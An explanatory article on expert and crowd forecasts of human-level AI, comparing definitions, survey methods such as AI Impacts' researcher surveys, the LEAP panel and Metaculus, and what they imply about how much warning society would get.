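# Expert forecasts of human-level AI and how much warning society would get

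## What the forecasts are about and what counts as warning

Forecasts of human-level AI are estimates of when machines will match people at most or all kinds of work. AI researchers, professional forecasters and modellers have published many, with dates from 2027 to the next century. People use these forecasts to decide how urgently to prepare, and the forecasts also affect whether society would have warning before such machines arrive. If forecasters keep expecting the machines around 2050 until they arrive in 2030, society will have had no warning.

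Two forecasts from 2026 show how widely predictions vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists and technical staff at leading AI companies, according to the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). But on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace all the human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work down.

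Part of the gap between the forecasts arose because the panel answered in April and May, before evidence of faster research inside AI companies led Lifland's group to revise its forecasts in November. But the two groups were also forecasting different events, and it is hard to say how much they disagree without defining those events.

### Five events that go by similar names

Two of the most common forecasting targets come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Another two come from Lifland's group, and their full wording is in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The fifth is AGI as the expert panel defines it.

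| Event | What the AI can do | Price or resources | Who must have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task, unaided and better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Nobody yet: feasibility is enough |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, unaided and better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Nobody yet: it is enough that someone could build the machines |
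| AGI, as the panel defines it | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour | Paying customers, and over half the panel must agree that it exists |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research, so well that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | A small share of the company's computing power | One developer |
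| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts; in practice, 95% of US remote jobs | Any tenth of those jobs on half the country's AI computing power | One developer, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours wondered whether respondents pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood. That would be odd, because the survey's instructions were to ignore any advantage that comes purely from being human.

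The panel's AGI is in some respects an easier target than HLMI. It leaves out surgery, plumbing and all other mainly physical work, and the AI may cost five times as much as a person. In another respect it is harder, since a system that a company kept for its own use would not count, however capable it was. The date also depends on a majority of panellists agreeing that the thing exists, and they could take a while to agree. (A footnote to the same results sets the bar at top human performance and not at the 90th percentile, so even one document can hold two versions.)

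The definition of a superhuman AI researcher has changed too. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) required an AI that could do the best researcher's job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies running as the company had human researchers. By December 2025 the group had dropped both multipliers and required only that the AI match the productivity of the company's best people. Forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher in 2027" was therefore a bolder claim in April 2025 than in November 2026.

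Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, expects a short step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, because an AI that does AI research can build better AI. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect superhuman AI to arrive late usually reject the idea of a short step. They think progress will have to wait for things outside a laboratory's control, such as data from fields other than AI research. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter. He is more confident that we cannot infer from a speedup in AI research whether the later step is easy.

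If the people with long timelines are right about this step, the forecasts of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher and 2050 for the panel's AGI could both be correct. But Lifland and colleagues also give a chance of between 35% and 65% that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. That is close to what the panel means by AGI, and the panel's median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. The two groups therefore disagree substantially even after accounting for their different definitions.

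Other well-known targets are harder to define. 80,000 Hours argues that the definition of AGI in a popular question on the forecasting site Metaculus is both too strict and too lax. It requires general robotic skill but not the ability to work independently for long stretches, so an AI might satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The AI company Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, had to define the term more precisely to make the prediction testable.

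### Feasible, built, sold, used

Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They counted a single task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to, so a system can be feasible before it exists. Feasibility is followed by a working system inside a company, then a product, then ordinary use, and there may be long delays between these stages. For example, an AI surgeon might be feasible for years before any hospital let it operate.

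The panel's AGI date refers to the product stage, but a superhuman AI researcher could do all its work inside the company that built it and never go on sale. Most people will judge AI by what they encounter at work or at home, which comes last in this sequence. An AI that speeds up AI research could change the pace of events well before then.

Forecasts also carry conditions that people tend to omit when quoting them. The HLMI question was conditional on science continuing "without major negative disruption". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's group announced that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this before, and that some members' assumptions had differed from what its published materials implied. If governments imposed a pause in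 early 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appeared that year, the November forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met.

### Reading a forecast as a distribution

A forecaster who gives only a year for the arrival of human-level AI leaves out most of what they believe. Their full belief is a curve, *F(t)*, which gives the probability that the year of arrival, *T*, is no later than year *t*. The curve starts near zero and rises with *t*, towards 1 if the forecaster is sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually and towards a lower value if not.

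Few people could draw such a curve offhand, so surveys ask for a few points on it, often the years by which the forecaster gives a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival. The 50% year is the forecaster's median, and it is usually the only one that appears in headlines.

The combined forecast from the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That works out to about 2.5 percentage points a year for the first four years and 2 points a year for the next twenty, so each of the years just ahead carried slightly more probability, on average, than each year in the two decades after them. Someone who heard only the 2047 date would miss the one-in-ten chance of HLMI by 2027 and have no reason to prepare for it, though people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely.

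Forecasts of this kind are often lopsided, with a short stretch before the median and a very long one after it. In December 2025, Lifland gave an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, while the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. Less than a year later, Lifland and colleagues thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, such a researcher can also do everything an automated coder does, so they now thought an automated coder would probably arrive by then too, near the early end of the December forecast.

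The lopsidedness also explains a common misreading of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within three years. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. If probability is concentrated in the next few years and then thins out over many decades, the most likely year comes well before the median.

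The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, on the panel's definition, would exist before 2100, and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would exist by 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional 50% date falls between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because the two figures are medians of separate answers. The 2050 date is also the middle of many experts' answers, so it doesn't show how early the most worried experts expected AGI.

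One partial remedy is to quote an earlier point on the probability curve. 80,000 Hours, for example, compared five groups of forecasters by the year in which each group's estimate reached 25%. The 10% year is often even more useful for questions about surprise.

### What it means to have warning

Whether society gets warning of human-level AI depends on whether people expect it before it arrives, whether there are visible precursors (earlier developments that make arrival within a few years more likely), and whether anyone acts in time. Any of these can happen without the others. People may expect human-level AI because they have extended a trend line, without having seen a dramatic precursor. They may see a striking precursor but disagree about what it means. Or they may expect human-level AI, see the precursors, and still do nothing.

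Warning time is the time between when a group starts to expect HLMI soon and when HLMI arrives. Its length depends heavily on what "expect" and "soon" mean. Suppose HLMI were to arrive in 2027. If a group counts as warned only once it gives a 50% chance of arrival within five years, the AI researchers of 2023 had no warning. If a 10% chance within five years is enough, they had about four years. A group can also expect HLMI before it arrives without giving useful warning, for example by predicting it "within five years" every year for half a century.

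What counts as a precursor depends on the disputes over definitions. If Mowshowitz is right that the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI is short, the first would be a strong sign that the second was close, perhaps too close for much to happen in between. If progress has to wait for data from other fields, a superhuman AI researcher would be a much weaker sign, and the gap would be longer.

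How much warning people need to act in time depends on what they have to do, so six months can be enough for some responses but not others. A company can postpone a product launch in a day, but passing a law takes longer, and agreeing on a treaty takes longer still.

How much warning people get depends on their access to AI models. Company staff can work with models before outsiders see them, while specialists elsewhere rely on what the companies publish or let outsiders inspect. When Lifland and colleagues changed their minds in November, the biggest reason was a report on how quickly Anthropic was making progress, written by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

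Governments get their information later or in a different form, and they may be watching for a different event. Participants in a discussion that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) wrote up in January thought that definitions based on test scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They wanted to know whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five contrasting futures that officials can use to test their policies, so they can prepare without settling on a date. Officials can also read about shorter timelines in the news. Nine days after the November update, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by the US government technology news site Nextgov, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.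 But an official who reads such an article may not believe it, or may lack the authority to act on it.

The public may be further behind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (a person with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

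To see how such differences could matter, suppose top-expert-dominating AI arrives in January 2040. By January 2035, most specialists expected it soon. The public had heard many such predictions before and didn't expect it until July 2039, when a new product began doing their jobs. The specialists therefore had five years' warning and the public had six months. A parliament that waited for its voters would have had four and a half years less to prepare than a ministry that acted on the specialists' view.

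## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers about human-level AI go back more than fifty years. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would be as intelligent as an adult human. Hardly any expected it within ten years, and most chose 20 years, 50 years or longer.

By January 2015 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, knew of twelve surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, which defined "human-level" slightly differently. Some were very small and polled people who already took the idea seriously. For *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI, which people who dismiss AGI are unlikely to attend. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sought a broader sample. In 2012 and 2013 they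 wrote to four groups, including conference-goers and the hundred most cited AI authors, and got 170 replies. The median reply gave a 50% chance by 2040 of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median date among the most cited authors was 2050.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and four colleagues tried to avoid picking experts by hand. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), they wrote in 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 researchers answered. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey with almost the same questions. Grace and colleagues give these dates for when the combined forecast reached 50%:

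| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later in the first period and 48 years earlier in the second.

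The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably didn't come from asking different people, even though the first covered two publication venues and the second covered six. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at the original two venues, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. Grace and colleagues also compared people who had answered in the same format in both years, and the shifts were too large to be explained by chance.

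Forecasts for nearer events changed much less. Both surveys included 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and composing a hit song, and the 50% dates for these moved only one year earlier on average. Eleven of them moved later. This is partly because a small change in the expected pace of progress moves a distant date more than a near one. But the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, and the same proportional cut to an eight-year wait would be more than two years. Distant dates may also shift more because researchers can't check a forecast for "every task" against current systems in the way they can compare a laundry-folding robot with this year's robots.

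### How three answers become a curve

AI Impacts reports in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that it collected the names of authors who had published in 2022 at six leading venues and found email addresses for 92% of them. It first ran a pilot study to test whether payment raised the response rate, then offered every participant $50. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

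AI Impacts put most questions to random subsets of respondents so that it could cover more subjects. It got 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on full automation of labour. Half of each group answered in the fixed-probabilities format, naming the years by which they would give the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half used the fixed-years format, giving the chance that the event would happen within set numbers of years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI).

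In either format, a respondent supplied only three points on a curve. Grace's team filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, which belongs to a family of curves that start at zero today and can have a long tail to the right. Its density is

f(t) = C · t^(k − 1) · e^(−t/θ),

where *t* is the number of years from now, *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and *C* makes the total probability equal to 1. Since *k* and *θ* are the only numbers that the team could adjust, a curve often can't pass exactly through all three of a person's answers.

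Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 66. A gamma curve with *k* = 1 and *θ* = 29 fits all three answers almost exactly. It also gives probabilities the researcher did not state, such as 29% within 10 years and 75% within 40.

The team then averaged the curves. For each future year, it added up every respondent's probability that HLMI would have arrived by then and divided by the number of respondents:

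F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may not be close to any researcher's own median. If one researcher's median is 10 years away, another's is 100 years away, and both curves have *k* = 1, the average reaches 50% after 26 years, when the first researcher's curve is at 83.5% and the second's is at 16.5%. Averaging the two medians would instead give 55 years.

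Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging both involve judgement calls. For example, fitting gamma curves makes it impossible to represent a researcher who thinks that HLMI may never arrive, because every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%.

The choice matters even more for full automation. The fixed-years questions usually stopped at 50 years, but the combined forecast for full automation doesn't reach 50% until 2116, 93 years out. For about half of the respondents, therefore, the curve near 2116 is an extrapolation from their answers about much earlier dates. The HLMI date of 2047 was only 24 years away, well inside the range the questions covered.

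### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Even allowing for some extrapolation, a 69-year gap between two such similar events is hard to defend as a belief about AI. Each respondent dated only one of the events, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and the gap must come mostly from the questions.

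The questions differed in their lead-up as well as their key word. Respondents asked about full automation first estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too. By the time they were asked about "all occupations", they had a date for a hard case in mind, and full automation could hardly come sooner. Respondents asked about HLMI did not go through these steps. They could easily have read "every task" as "tasks in general", and anyone who pictures a typical task will give a date that is too early for the last one.

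The question on full automation also didn't tell respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, as the HLMI question did, so some answers may allow for wars or economic collapse. But respondents would need very strong fears of such events to explain the seven-decade gap between the two forecasts.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. It was more than sixty years in all three surveys, so one unusual sample does not explain it. The gap suggests that most researchers have no settled belief about when machines will outdo people and work out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

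One reason to prefer the later date is that people gave it after thinking about particular jobs. But another calculation in the survey supports the earlier one. Grace's team asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If an area had come 40% of the way in ten years, it would need another 15 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation.

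This method ignores acceleration, though 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 17% said the first half. Accounting for acceleration would make the projected date even earlier. But a projection for a typical area is little guide to the hardest one, and neither HLMI nor full automation can arrive until AI can handle the hardest.

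The wording of the question could easily determine whether anyone treats the forecast as a warning. Researchers who were asked about HLMI gave it a 10% chance by 2027, four years after the survey, while those who were asked about full automation gave it a 10% chance by 2037. A government that starts preparing when experts see a 10% chance within five years would have acted on the HLMI answers but not on the full automation answers.

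### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Forecasts for the same event also depended on the question format. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 (17 years away) in the fixed-probabilities format, but by 2057 (34 years away) in the fixed-years format. The headline date of 2047 comes from pooling the two.

The fixed-years format led to later dates than the fixed-probabilities format in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. A researcher with consistent beliefs would produce the same curve in both formats. For example, someone who answers 3, 20 and 66 years when the probabilities are fixed should answer 29%, 50% and 75% when the years are fixed.

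One possible cause is that each format gives respondents a different starting point. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of existing implies that there is such a year, so respondents may think of HLMI as something that will happen. When asked for the chance within ten years, they may give a small number, as people do for dramatic events in the near future. Both effects would push the dates apart in the direction the surveys found, but this is speculation.

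People outside the field may be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues mention a case from *Forecasting existential risks* by Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and know the subject, which probably makes them somewhat less sensitive to wording.

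About 850 people answered the HLMI question in each format, enough for many of their individual errors to cancel out in the average. But if the wording pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, a larger sample would not remove that error. The 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence band than the 2022 one because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

The shift towards earlier dates is better supported than any of the dates themselves, because the questions have hardly changed between surveys. If a question format moves everyone's answers by a similar amount each time, the change from one survey to the next is still informative. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

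### Who answered, and who did not

All of these figures come from the 15% of researchers who replied. A reader commenting on Grace's online summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who were not worried about AI might never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently.

Only 15% of the researchers responded, so the views of those who didn't could change the results a great deal. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If nonrespondents would have given it 40%, the figure for all the researchers would be 41.5%. Grace and colleagues point out that this response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size, but that doesn't show that nonrespondents hold similar views to respondents.

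AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods has better evidence. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people had little reason to expect questions about danger. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which suggests that few quit because they objected to the questions. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was still 5%.

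This answers much of the objection about risk. It helps less with timelines, since a researcher can expect HLMI early without being worried about it at all.

AI Impacts also checked who had replied. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, but they made up only around a tenth of the total, so this had a limited effect on the results. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected HLMI sooner than others, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

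The regional difference has appeared in all three surveys. In 2016, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so they probably did not have such different evidence about AI. Their forecasts may depend a good deal on what they learned about technology before they became researchers, or what they hear about it outside work.

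Researchers' forecasts may also depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could cause explosive growth. The sample is too small to show how large this difference is across the field, but it suggests that the average forecast in a large survey depends partly on its mix of academics and company staff. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to keep more of the most advanced coding and research systems for their own use. If they are right, many respondents to future surveys will make their forecasts without having seen the best systems.

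### How far researchers disagree

Researchers also disagree widely when they answer the same question in the same format. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that answers to many questions were so far apart that only a minority of respondents can be nearly right. When asked about the argument that AI doing research would set off a rapid explosion in progress, for instance, 23% thought it quite unlikely to be correct and 9% thought it quite likely.

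The combined forecast doesn't show how much individual researchers disagree. An average of 50% by 2047 could mean that every researcher thinks the chances are even, or that half of them are certain HLMI will have arrived by then and half are certain it will not. If everyone is unsure, it makes sense to prepare for both outcomes while waiting for new evidence. If there are two confident camps, it is more useful to find out what each of them knows, because at least one is badly wrong.

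Wide disagreement also makes it easy to find warning in hindsight, because some researchers will have predicted roughly the right year whenever HLMI arrives. Their forecasts will have helped only if other people had a reason to listen to them in particular, and an anonymous survey doesn't provide one.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The sample again consists of people who had published at top AI venues. It is smaller than the 2023 sample but more than twice as large as the 2022 one. The title suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again.

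At least one of the answers looked far too cautious by autumn 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

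The 21-month delay between the 2024 survey and its release is a problem because researchers' expectations can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their expectations for HLMI moved by 13 years in fourteen months. The 2024 results may therefore have been out of date when they came out in the autumn of 2026. The journal article on the 2023 survey also came out two years after researchers had responded, although Grace had posted a summary within three months.

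### What researchers' guesses are worth

Many people object that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. They know how AI systems work, but the date of HLMI also depends on investment, regulation, the supply of chips and other things they do not study. Experts in many fields have predicted events in their own subject poorly. Grace and colleagues accept this, and count the framing effects as further evidence that the forecasts are not accurate. They write that the predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", but that they are one important source of evidence among several.

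AI Impacts also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate a technology or rush it forward is already relying on a guess about what it will do. Where no trustworthy model exists, AI Impacts argues, the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. It acknowledges that the numbers are rough, and says a worrying result is often a reason to study the question urgently rather than act on the exact figure.

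Researchers' expertise is a good reason to ask them, but it doesn't show that their dates are better than those of other informed people. Expertise should help most on questions close to their work, such as whether a particular method is running into difficulties, and least on the forecast that people quote, which is a date decades away when AI will be able to do everything humans do.

The surveys are also useful for judging how much warning society would get, even if the forecasts are wrong, because they record what a large group of specialists expected at a particular time. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2030. The combined forecast from 2023 gave it about a 16% chance of arriving by then, assuming that the probability rose steadily between the 10% and 50% dates. AI researchers as a group would therefore have regarded it as unlikely but well within the range of possibility.

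The wording of the questions makes even this record less clear. Researchers put the chance of full automation of labour by 2030 below 10%, so a historian who looked up that forecast instead would probably conclude that the event had surprised them.

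## Panels of experts, superforecasters and public forecasters

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), five or six questions about AI roughly once a month, with prizes for accuracy. It plans to continue for at least three years. The panel's median expert expects AGI in 2050. AI Impacts, by contrast, draws up a new list of researchers for each survey and pays them the same regardless of how accurate their forecasts are.

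### Who sits on the panel

The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It drew up separate lists for computer science, economics, AI companies and policy institutes, then added people from *Time* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and others whom invitees recommended. By the end of the third wave, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts had completed at least one survey, and 119 of them worked in AI policy. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier projects.

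Of the 4,013 people on the four lists of experts, 280 (7%) took part. That is less than half the response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, though LEAP requires much more work from participants. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly survey. The response rate was 3.5% on the industry list and 11% on the policy list.

The institute compared its respondents with the group it had first set out to reach. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of the target group. Another difference was that 8% of respondents worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of the target group. Reweighting the answers to correct for such differences hardly changed the overall forecasts.

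That largely settles the worry about effective altruism, at least for the questions in the first three waves. It is less reassuring about company staff, because the reweighting uses fewer than thirty people to represent them, and those people may not think like the colleagues who ignored the invitation. For example, researchers who expect AGI in two years may be less willing to spend time on a monthly survey.

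LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters half that. It awards the accuracy prizes using proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who thinks an event has probability *p* but reports *q* faces an expected penalty of

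p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when *q* = *p*.

Nobody will be able to score AGI forecasts about 2050 for a long time, so the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find out who is most accurate about the near future and then look at those people's views of the distant future. The panel's early results were poor. By the time of the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, benchmark scores had outpaced most panellists' near-term forecasts. Someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may also be no better than anyone else at predicting when an event decades away will happen.

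### Forty per cent by 2050

LEAP's questions about AGI came in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert's dates apply only if AGI comes before 2100, so each chance has to be multiplied by the 80% chance of that:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the overall probability rises steadily between these dates, it reaches 25% in about 2042 and 50% in about 2057. Anyone who quotes 2050 as the year by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance is therefore about seven years too early.

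Multiplying the medians of separate answers gives only an approximate result. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%. If it does arrive by then, they put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 50%, 90% and 20%, respectively. The medians of the two sets of answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives overall chances of AGI by 2050 of 47.5%, 72% and 10%, and the median of those is 47.5%.

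Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047. In LEAP's first three waves, however, they had generally expected a little less progress than the experts.

The experts' date was 24 years away when they gave it, as the HLMI date had been in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that such forecasts continue an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead. If so, the date will keep moving later. LEAP can test this by asking the same people again in a few years. If their median in 2029 is 2053, again 24 years away, habit will look like a good explanation.

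The institute has already asked one question twice, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

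These averages hide many individual changes in both directions. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. Participants evidently interpreted the same nine months of news quite differently. A series of one-off surveys would have shown the small average rise, but not how many people had become less impressed.

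### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The rapid scenario was closest to what the leaders of AI companies were predicting. In the first version of its white paper, the institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most resemble that scenario.

The question actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the white paper, spotted the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

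Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability of *p*. They expect a share *a* of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scored the answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average share they expect:

s = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

With *p* = 23%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, the answer should be 36%. With the same *a* and *b*, an expert who answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. The predicted share is sure to match the probability only if the expert expects the whole panel to agree and be right.

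Few panellists probably did this algebra. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The published average probably mixes probabilities with predicted votes, and nobody can now separate them.

The institute corrected the wording, so that the average expert now "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question because people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress has been, whereas the institute can count votes and reward accurate predictions of them. Ezra Karger, one of the white paper's authors, added that other evidence supported its main findings. titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the rest of the white paper, but would have asked for the probability directly and used a second question, about votes, for scoring. That seems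 the better design, since most readers want the answer to the direct question.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Panellists who expected less than "slow" progress had no lower option, and the high starting point may have influenced other panellists' idea of normal progress.

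The AGI question has a milder version of the voting problem. It does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that a majority will vote that AGI has arrived. An expert who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should therefore answer 2040.

Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, objected to how a later wave of the panel was summarized. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it complained that a blog post had made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did.

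### The crowd on Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and about 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To count, a single system has to pass four tests. One is a two-hour conversation in which it must pass for human while judges try to expose it as a machine. The judges can send it images and audio files as well as text, according to the criteria copied in *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, another forecasting site. The other three, according to Longterm Wiki, are a robotics test and two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and APPS (programming problems).

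Metaculus forecasters moved their median date from April 2030 around early 2025 to June 2033 in late October 2025, then back to November 2030 around the middle of 2026. After 10 November 2026, the median was 15 April 2030, 11 days later than the date from early 2025. But the time left until the median date had fallen from about five years to less than three and a half.

The range of likely dates changed even more. In October 2025, the middle half of the crowd's probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045. By mid-2026 it ran from March 2028 to October 2036, about half as long. Most of the change was at the later end, as forecasters thought it less likely that general AI would take decades.

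Metaculus also has an easier question, posed by a user, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must, for example, solve the maths section of an American college entrance exam from pictures and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. When that article appeared, the median date was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 passed without any system meeting the criteria. Early in 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected one to do so in June 2028, and by the middle of the year their forecast had moved to September 2027.

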